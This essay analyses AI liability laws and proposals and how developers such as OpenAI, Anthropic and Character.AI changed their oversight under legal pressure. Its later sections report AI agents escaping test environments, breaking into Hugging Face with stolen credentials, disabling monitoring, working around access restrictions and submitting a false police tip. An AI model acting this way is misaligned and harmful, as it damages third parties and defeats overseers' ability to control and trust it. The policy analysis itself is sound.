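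A victim has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data, with exceptions for property and data in professional use. The stranger who lost $50,000 to an AI agent's fraud would recover nothing under the directive, because it doesn't cover purely financial loss.

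Once a victim shows that her claim is plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. If the technology is so complex that a defect or causal link is still excessively difficult to prove, the victim only has to show that it is likely. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

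These rules make missing records less useful to a developer. In the earlier testing example, a strictly liable developer ran the test only if victims could prove more than 80% of harms without its records. The presumptions should raise the share that victims can prove, though nobody yet knows by how much. The presumptions also give developers a modest reason to study how their models work, because a developer that can explain what its model did can more easily rebut them. But the duty to disclose covers only evidence the developer has, so a court can make it compile existing information into a new document but not produce the results of a test it never ran.

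A developer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available, not the developer's own, so a developer that chooses not to investigate cannot use the defence for flaws that others knew how to find. The defence has an awkward effect on shared research, because if one developer publishes a way to detect deception in models, every developer loses the defence for flaws that the method would reveal. Member states can disallow the defence in some circumstances.

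Under the directive, a manufacturer's responsibility continues after release. Manufacturers can normally argue that a defect didn't exist when they put the product on the market. This argument fails if the defect comes from software, or from a missing safety update, while the product is still under the manufacturer's control, which includes the ability to supply updates. A developer that runs a model on its own servers therefore has a reason to keep monitoring it and fixing problems. A developer that has published its model's weights can more easily argue that it no longer controls the copies. The directive may therefore partly repeat the weakness of vicarious liability, which rewards a developer for giving up control.

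In 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on carelessness. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that a defendant's carelessness had caused what the system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Claims for purely financial loss therefore depend on each country's own law, without the proposed presumptions.

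### State laws on autonomy, disclosure and chatbots

California has removed one defence without creating any new liability. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. That defence would have been most useful to developers that supervised their systems least. The plaintiff still has to prove every element of the claim, and the defendant can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or blame someone else. Developers therefore still have a reason to avoid testing, because a developer that recorded a danger in its own tests will find it harder to argue that the danger was unforeseeable.

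California, New York and Illinois also have laws aimed at the developers of the most advanced models. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They must also send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report one.

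These laws penalize developers for breaking a promise or failing to file a report, not for causing harm. Under SB 53, only California's attorney general can seek penalties, of up to $1 million per violation. If a developer's plan includes a testing programme that costs $10 million a year, skipping the programme would save far more than the fine for a single violation. The developer could also avoid breaking its promise by revising the plan and publishing its reasons.

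The plan may matter more in an ordinary negligence case, where a plaintiff could use a departure from it as evidence of carelessness. This gives a developer a reason to follow its plan, but also to promise little in it. Incident reports create a similar problem, because a developer that monitors closely will find more incidents to report. Outside audits would help with both problems. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, describes a House discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, that would require audits, published plans and incident reports nationally. In return, the draft would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

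A pending New Jersey bill would impose strict liability for harm from chatbots. Developers would be liable however careful they were, so the bill would reward research that prevents harm even if no court could evaluate that research. Because the bill covers only chatbots, it could also encourage companies to move to other products, the effect Ramakrishnan predicted for liability in consumer markets.

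### The federal bill on hacking by AI agents

The Trump administration has so far preferred existing liability law to new safety rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks support holding developers financially responsible. On 9 October 2026, a new federal task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately or face unspecified consequences. But legal experts told Eastland that existing cybersecurity and product liability laws may be too weak for the government to hold anyone accountable for what AI agents do.

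Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, prosecutors have to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, as Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, nobody at OpenAI had told them to. The lawyer Elimu Kajunju argues that only the first company to have such an incident could plausibly deny knowing that its models might do this. If courts agreed, developers would gain little by not investigating, because the public incidents alone would show that they knew of the risk. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the law as it stands.

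In October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would make both the developers and the operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). According to a Taiwanese news report (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*), a developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases.

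The bill's trigger for developer liability counters the incentive to avoid knowledge fairly well, because it gives developers a reason to test their agents and act on the results. A developer that never tested its agent's hacking ability could still be liable because it should have known of the danger, while one that did test could protect itself by adding reasonable safeguards, even if its records showed that it knew. The trigger for operator liability requires actual knowledge, which gives operators a reason not to read their agents' logs. A developer that tests its own agents, as OpenAI was doing, could be both developer and operator.

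Murphy has said executives could go to prison. A company can insure its executives against damages but not against a prison sentence, so the threat could influence even a founder who would gain a great deal from a risky release. It could also make executives less willing to write down what they know.

At a Senate hearing the day before, the law professor Paul Ohm had urged Congress to go further and make AI developers strictly liable, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He also warned that criminal laws written for humans often require proof of intent. Hawley's position conflicts with that of the White House and much of his party. As of early December 2026, none of the federal proposals described here, including his bill, had become law. Bills that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in January 2027 will lapse, though their sponsors can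 reintroduce them.

### Easier lawsuits and a duty of care

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act on 7 October 2026. The bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). That could help people like the defrauded stranger. The effect on oversight would depend on whether she still had to prove that the developer was careless, since only strict liability would reward precautions that a court cannot see.

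Two Senate drafts would base liability on carelessness. Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of March 2026 would give developers and deployers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that combined a duty of care with power for the government to block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

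A duty of care does little to deter a developer from risking a disaster it could never pay for. The power to block a release would give even that developer a reason to be careful, because it would lose the income from a blocked model. To release a model, the developer would have to convince officials that the model was safe, which could reward testing and perhaps research into how the model works.

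The September draft would override state AI laws, while Blackburn's draft would override some of them but let states offer stronger protection. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) notes that Blackburn's draft may leave general state consumer-protection law largely in place. If a federal law replaced state tort claims with a weaker duty, developers could have less reason to be careful than they do now.

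### The AI LEAD Act and the limits of a design-defect test

The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and the Democratic senator Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let victims sue under federal law. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* lists a defective design, a missing warning, a broken express promise about the product and an unreasonably dangerous product as grounds for holding a developer liable. A deployer would count as a developer if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. The bill would also void contract terms that unreasonably limit liability, which would rule out much of what Dean Ball proposed to settle by negotiation. It would override state law only where the two conflict (Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*).

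The sponsors of the Hawley-Durbin bill want companies to design systems safely instead of rushing them to market, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Josh Hawley's office. The bill gives developers a clear reason to build safeguards into a model, because a plaintiff can point to a safer design the developer could have used. It does much less to encourage oversight outside the model.

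Ramakrishnan illustrates the problem with two California jury instructions. In a design-defect case, the plaintiff must prove that the product's design was a substantial factor in harming her. The company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks, and the jury considers whether a safer design was feasible and what it would have cost. In a negligence case, the jury decides what a reasonably careful person would have done in the defendant's situation.

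Suppose a developer's software flags suspicious requests for employees to review, and an overworked employee misses signs that a customer is planning a cyberattack. The developer may have hired too few reviewers, but that is not a flaw in the model's design. A jury deciding a design-defect claim would consider only the software, while a jury deciding a negligence claim can also consider the staffing and whether better software would have made fewer reviewers acceptable.

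Replacing the employees with an AI monitor doesn't necessarily solve this. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer uses a separate model, which it doesn't sell, to check the outputs of all its other models. If the monitor misses a cyberattack, product liability applies only if the monitor is part of the product that the developer distributed. That might depend on whether the monitor sends its conclusions back to the other models or works separately. A developer could reduce its exposure to product liability by keeping the monitor separate, even if connecting it would make the system safer.

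A jury that must compare alternative designs is also considering the wrong question if the developer's mistake was to release the model without enough testing. A developer writes some parts of a model's design, such as its standing instructions, but most of the model's behaviour comes from training. Catherine Sharkey, a prominent advocate of product liability for AI, argues that plaintiffs can use a developer's choices about testing and training data to support their claims. Ramakrishnan agrees, but thinks the instruction to compare designs will lead jurors to give those choices the wrong weight.

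Many states let a plaintiff bring a negligence claim alongside a design-defect claim, which reduces the problem. But in *Lambert v. General Motors* (1998), a California appeals court held that a jury could not find both that a car's design had no defects and that the company had designed it negligently. A jury that focuses on the finished model may also pay less attention to how the developer monitored it.

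Product liability does not cover models that a developer never sells or distributes, even when they are used for more than in-house testing. Ramakrishnan imagines a company that uses an unreleased model to advertise its chatbots on message boards. The model encourages a man's delusions about his brother, and the man attacks the brother. The brother could sue for negligence, but not under product liability. The same is true if an employee steals a poorly guarded model, or if the developer lends it to an outside tester without checking whether the tester is trustworthy. The EU directive may leave a smaller gap, because it also covers products that a company puts into commercial use without selling them.

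Product liability developed to protect consumers, which can put other people harmed by a product at a disadvantage. In a 1998 case, *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives*, victims of a bomb made from fertiliser sued the fertiliser's manufacturer. A federal appeals court dismissed the claim because the victims could not show that the product was less safe than a farmer would expect. Similar reasoning could protect the developer of an AI model that works as a hacker expects. Ramakrishnan is open to product liability for AI, but only as an addition to negligence. Without negligence claims, developers would have little reason under tort law to hire human monitors, secure unreleased models or check who gets access to them.

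### The RISE Act's reward for disclosure

The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would create a safe harbour for developers whose systems are used by professionals such as doctors and lawyers. Developers would not be liable for a system's errors if they published documents describing the model and the instructions that shape its behaviour, and told professionals about the system's known limitations and failure modes. They would have to update these documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering an important failure. As introduced, the bill would preserve state claims for fraud, knowing misrepresentation and conduct outside professional use, and would not give reckless developers immunity.

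Under the safe harbour, a developer loses little by disclosing a known flaw, but has little reason to look for others. Suppose doctors' use of a diagnostic model is likely to cause $10 million of harm, and $1 million of research would reveal a flaw that the developer could fix for another $500,000, preventing $3 million of that harm. A strictly liable developer would do the research because it would save $1.5 million. With the safe harbour, the developer owes nothing for errors whether or not it does the research, so it would lose money by doing it.

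Doctors would still be liable for their own carelessness, and better information would help them decide when to check the system's advice. But a short list of known failures could mean either that the system is safe or that nobody tested it properly. A safe harbour that also required specified tests by an outside evaluator would make it easier to tell which.

| Law or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Trigger | Effect on developer oversight |
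|---|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products placed on the market from 9 December | Defect, including a missing safety update while the maker keeps control | Rewards fixing problems after release and having evidence to rebut a presumption |
| EU AI Liability Directive | Withdrawn in 2025 | Carelessness | None |
| California AB 316 | In force | No new trigger; removes the defence that the AI acted autonomously | Makes it less useful to leave a system unsupervised |
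| California, New York and Illinois frontier laws | Enacted; New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Mainly failure to publish, follow or report what the law requires | Rewards keeping safety promises, but also making modest ones |
| New Jersey chatbot bill | Pending | Harm, regardless of fault | Rewards any precaution that saves more than it costs; may drive companies from the market |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Pending | For developers, inadequate safeguards plus knowledge they had or should have had | Rewards testing for hacking ability and acting on the results |
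| CLAIM Act | Draft | Harm to third parties; the role of fault is the main question for oversight | Gives developers more reason to protect strangers |
| Senate duty-of-care drafts | Drafts | Carelessness | Reward precautions that courts can recognise; a power to block releases would add a reason to prove safety first |
| AI LEAD Act | Pending | Mainly a defective design or missing warning | Rewards built-in constraints more than human monitoring or care with internal models |
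| RISE Act | Pending | Loss of immunity through inadequate disclosure or recklessness | Rewards disclosing known flaws, but not searching for unknown ones |

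## How AI developers have behaved under legal pressure

AI developers have repeatedly tightened oversight of their systems since families and state governments began suing them. But a lawsuit over a death usually comes with news coverage, regulators' questions and worried customers, any of which could prompt the same change. A change made before a suit can't be a reaction to it, but the company may have made the change because it expected to be sued.

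### Character.AI and the limits of suing a small company

In February 2024 a 14-year-old in Florida, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself after months of talking to chatbots on the app Character.AI. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, Character Technologies. She also sued its founders and Google, which had recently hired the founders and licensed the company's technology.

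On 21 May 2025 a federal judge let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* proceed, in the Florida ruling mentioned earlier that treated a chatbot as a product. *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments* (Payne, 2025) reports that she rejected, for now, the company's argument that the First Amendment protects its chatbots' output. She kept Google in the case because Garcia alleged that it had been closely involved in the technology, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Google replied that it had not created, designed or managed the app. The companies settled with Garcia in January 2026 on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided whether anyone had been careless.

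Character.AI announced new safety features on the day Garcia sued, including a pop-up that directed users to a suicide hotline when they typed certain phrases. In December 2024, days after two Texas families sued, it announced a separate model for teenagers. In November 2025, it took its strictest measure and stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

All of these were constraints, and the early ones followed the lawsuits so closely that the lawsuits probably affected at least their timing. The ban is harder to attribute to the lawsuits because it came more than a year after Garcia sued and six months after the ruling. By then the Federal Trade Commission had demanded information from the company, and senators had proposed banning such chatbots for minors. The company itself cited news reports and questions from regulators.

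Character.AI, once valued at more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval. Character.AI announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the service would keep running.

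Anyone with an unpaid claim now has to share what is left with the company's other creditors. If ten families each proved $10 million in losses and nobody else were owed anything, $32 million would pay each of them 32 cents on the dollar. In practice, secured lenders are paid first. A buyer in this kind of sale can also usually take over a business free of the seller's old debts, so the chatbots can keep operating while the claims stay with a company that has nothing else to sell. The buyer would be liable only for harm done after the sale.

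This is the judgment-proof problem described earlier, except that the models predict a company close to ruin will gamble, and Character.AI instead gave up its youngest users almost a year before it went bankrupt. It may have expected regulators to force the change anyway. The lawsuits also may not explain the bankruptcy, since the company had lost its founders and was competing with much richer developers.

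The claim against Google probably matters more for future incentives. If a large developer can be sued over a start-up it helps, it has a reason to check how the start-up uses its technology, or to avoid start-ups altogether, as some chemical companies did with makers of medical implants.

### OpenAI after the Raine suit

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam killed himself. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), they alleged that Altman had brought forward the 2024 launch of the GPT-4o model to compete with Google, and that this "made proper safety testing impossible". Their lawyers said that OpenAI had tested the model for a week instead of months.

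They also pointed to OpenAI's written guidelines for its models. In July 2022, these required the chatbot to refuse to discuss self-harm. According to TIME, OpenAI changed them shortly before releasing GPT-4o in May 2024, instructing the chatbot not to "change or quit the conversation" but also not to encourage self-harm. If the Raines are right, OpenAI loosened a constraint and shortened its monitoring when few people had sued a developer over a chatbot.

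In their *First Amended Complaint*, the Raines claim both strict product liability and negligence, so a jury could consider OpenAI's testing as well as the finished model.

In its November 2025 answer to the Raines' complaint, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times (MLex, *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine*, 2025). It also argued that it had tested the model thoroughly, as Ramakrishnan notes. The testing defence depends on OpenAI's test records, which will instead help the Raines if the family is right about the single week of testing.

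OpenAI changed ChatGPT quickly after the Raines sued. On the day of the suit, it acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. In late September it launched parental controls, which let parents limit a teenager's use and receive a warning if the system detects signs of serious distress. It also began work on software that estimates whether a user is under 18. The Raines had asked for parental controls, mandatory age checks and an automatic end to conversations about methods of suicide. OpenAI adopted the parental controls and a weaker version of the age checks, but it did not adopt the automatic end to those conversations.

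The overlap suggests that the suit influenced which safeguards OpenAI chose, but it doesn't show that the prospect of paying damages was the reason. OpenAI had already added reminders to take breaks three weeks before the suit, and the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots two weeks after it. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, spoke with Altman about the suit and other reports of harm to children. Bonta said afterwards that he was "encouraged" and that OpenAI was working urgently, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025).

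Bonta had unusual influence over OpenAI because the company was trying to restructure as a for-profit that autumn, and the public broadcaster KQED reports that the restructuring was tied to an agreement with him. A delay could have cost OpenAI far more than a verdict for one family. Public sympathy for the Raines also gave OpenAI a strong reason to act, as did the views of its own staff, some of whom had worried about the launch of GPT-4o.

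Parental controls and age estimates mainly constrain the system, although alerting parents also requires monitoring. Other families also sued, so later changes have even more possible causes.

### The states sue over chatbots

In June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, accusing it of "suppressing internal safety warnings" and deceiving the public about ChatGPT's dangers, according to the Florida Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. Florida is seeking a court order against the alleged practices and asking the court to hold Sam Altman personally liable, so the case could show whether a founder can be held liable as an officer.

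Eight more attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to hurt themselves or others. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children and would keep improving them.

It is too early to tell whether the state suits against OpenAI have changed how it behaves. They could affect the company differently from the families' suits, because a state that wants a court order has less reason to accept a confidential payment. A court order can also require a particular safeguard even if it would cost the company more than paying for the harm.

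### Agents that left their test environments

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards removed to measure their full ability. The models found a previously unknown flaw in a service they were allowed to use, and moved between machines on OpenAI's network until they reached one with internet access. From there they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, partly with stolen credentials. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

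OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on 18 August, describes new safeguards and gives two reasons for them, the break-in and early evidence that Astra, a model not yet released, might cross the most serious threshold for hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. For two weeks, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which models learn from rewards.

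A second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. It began after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then moved this training offline and used its strongest models to attack the new barriers. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how these models looked for ways to escape virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be separate. OpenAI has also built a system, described in its *Control Room*, that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it.

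Anthropic responded to the same break-in by checking its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July, reported that a search of roughly 141,000 test transcripts had found that Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. In August, staff collecting transcripts to share with METR noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million more closely, and found nothing else as serious (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026)).

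On 9 October Anthropic published another report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had run commands on a server by exploiting a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

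| Change in 2026 | Kind of oversight | Explanations other than liability |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic searches its test transcripts (July to September) | Monitoring | A competitor's public failure; METR's review; staff concern |
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning (August) | Constraining | The break-in itself; a threshold in its own safety framework; reputation |
| OpenAI pauses its most capable models (September) | Constraining | Another failure of containment; fear of losing control of a model |
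| Anthropic suspends live internet access in evaluations (October) | Constraining | Government agencies among those affected; reputation; security |
| OpenAI moves frontier training offline (October) | Constraining, with monitoring to detect escapes | Protecting its own network; regulators; customers worried about security |

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, after every change in the table. The suit therefore did not cause the changes, although the expectation of one may have contributed, since Bonta's office had already sent OpenAI subpoenas. But the companies mostly cited the incidents when explaining their changes, and two developers in different legal positions made similar changes within weeks. A developer whose agents take over part of its own network has a reason to contain them even if it never pays a victim anything.

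The safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit parent may also have contributed. It had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns over OpenAI's restructuring. The committee's head, Zico Kolter, revealed this when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. The suit concerned OpenAI's structure and had little to do with harm from AI, but it made new information about oversight public.

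### What California wants from OpenAI

In *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. He alleges that OpenAI missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. His central accusation is therefore that OpenAI failed to monitor its agents.

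In California's suit against OpenAI, Bonta relies on the state's law against unfair competition and on public nuisance, an old doctrine that covers activities endangering the community. Product liability would have been a poor fit because OpenAI had not sold the models. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them. OpenAI's spokesperson responded that the suit singles out the company for a problem every major AI lab has found, as Boone reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

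The fines alone might deter very little. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that California seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant. OpenAI told the attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 of these episodes as one violation each, a defendant would owe $200,000. A court could instead count every customer OpenAI misled, and the total would be much larger. But an order to stop a kind of testing, or to give up the profits from it, would probably matter more to the company than a fine of either size.

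### When a company's own words become evidence

Plaintiffs have used developers' disclosures against them, as the models of deliberate ignorance predicted. Bonta cites OpenAI's October report that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring. He also cites a research report, published a month later, that found AI models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Both reports came from the kind of monitoring and research that a liability rule should encourage.

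The families' lawyers have also used warnings from safety staff. In 2024 a senior OpenAI researcher said on leaving that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and Altman replied publicly that the company had more to do. The *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) and the *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) both quote the exchange. Once such a statement is public, any later plaintiff can use it at no cost.

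So far, much of this material has come from public posts and journalists. The Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, expects to show a jury that OpenAI's safety team objected to releasing GPT-4o, according to Gizmodo. If he succeeds, companies could listen to their safety teams more often, or they could discourage staff from putting objections in writing.

In spring 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, and explained that it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback in training. OpenAI had traced the model's behaviour to a cause, which is a form of interpretability research. The Lines complaint quotes the company's admission that the model's answers became "overly supportive but disingenuous" as evidence that the product was dangerous.

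Published promises carry a similar risk. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its own safety framework required, according to Fortune (2026). California's SB 53 had made such frameworks binding a month earlier. OpenAI argued that the wording required those safeguards only for models that could also act independently over long periods.

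But staying silent is also risky. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of thwarting his investigation, saying that it answered subpoenas with blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. A company that expects the state to investigate may therefore benefit from reporting early. The argument for early reporting is weaker when nobody outside the company knows about the problem.

Developers that disclose incidents can face public criticism even if no one sues. Anthropic's Claude submitted a false tip about unsolved murders through a form on a Philadelphia police website. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police objected to slow monitoring, but a developer that had never checked for such incidents would have avoided the criticism.

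Anthropic and OpenAI have nevertheless continued to publish reports of this kind. This is evidence against the strongest version of the theory, in which a developer investigates nothing that might hurt it in court. Both have legal departments that could have advised against searching millions of transcripts. Reputation, the beliefs of their staff and the hope of shaping regulation may outweigh the legal risk for now. But this evidence comes only from developers that disclose their findings, so it does not show how many others chose not to look.

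### Evaluators inside the companies

Developers have begun to let outside evaluators work inside their offices. OpenAI has supported outside tests of its models since GPT-4, before any of these lawsuits, but evaluators usually got access to a model only shortly before release. Tests that late could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which happened much earlier in development (Apollo Research, *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, 2026).

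Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had given a team from METR access similar to an employee's. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company says it did so because it wanted public accountability and because of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a pledge by AI companies to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The company cannot veto METR's conclusions, but it can require some redactions.

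METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold information that could speed up other developers, so competition explains the redactions better than fear of lawsuits does, at least by the company's own account.

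OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on the day California sued it. The suit cannot have prompted all four, because one evaluator, Transluce, had announced its agreement three days earlier. In September Altman had promised evaluators employee-level access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), points out that OpenAI cites the White House Accord and leaves out Altman's stronger promise. He also thinks nobody was forcing the company to act.

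Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes terms that let Transluce staff read the reasoning that models write before they answer. The staff can also study at least one model used only inside OpenAI, but they cannot publish results about it. OpenAI can ask for redactions, but the safety committee of its nonprofit parent receives the full report.

The restriction on internal models is a serious gap, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on experimental models. The committee can act on what it reads there, but competitors, customers and potential victims cannot.

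Redaction keeps information from the public more reliably than from a court. None of the terms Transluce published would prevent a plaintiff from asking a judge for the full report. Inviting an evaluator therefore adds to a developer's legal risk because it creates an expert record of what the company knew, although that record could also support a defence of reasonable care. AI developers have neither a confidential system for sharing inspection reports, as nuclear operators do, nor the reduced penalties that Arlen and Kraakman propose for firms that monitor and report.

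### Whether liability has produced interpretability research

None of the changes described here is a clear case of liability leading a developer to study how its models work. The closest cases both involve OpenAI. Its account of why GPT-4o flattered users came before the Raine suit and is better explained by the public complaints that preceded it. Its statement about long conversations came on the day of the suit, but described when the safeguards weaken without explaining what inside the model causes this.

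The agent incidents needed explaining, which led to more of this work. METR examined the agents' reasoning and concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, a more specific explanation than the early one that they were looking for the answers. Anthropic examined why its models had continued after reaching real systems and found that they had been told they were in a simulation. Neither company's account mentions a legal claim as the reason for the investigation.

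*Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Goodfire, which specialises in studying models' internal workings, as one of OpenAI's four evaluators. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a related project in which six people will spend four months investigating whether training encourages models to undermine oversight and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. These changes are the most relevant to interpreting models, and OpenAI connects them to the White House Accord.

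The remedies plaintiffs request help explain the pattern. The Raines asked for age checks, parental controls and an end to certain conversations, all of which a judge can describe in an order and later verify. They did not ask OpenAI to find out why its model behaved as it did. Bonta comes closer to asking for this, writing that the need to understand how AI models operate "has never been higher". If a court ordered OpenAI to investigate and report the causes of each loss of control, liability law would require this research directly instead of encouraging it through the threat of damages.
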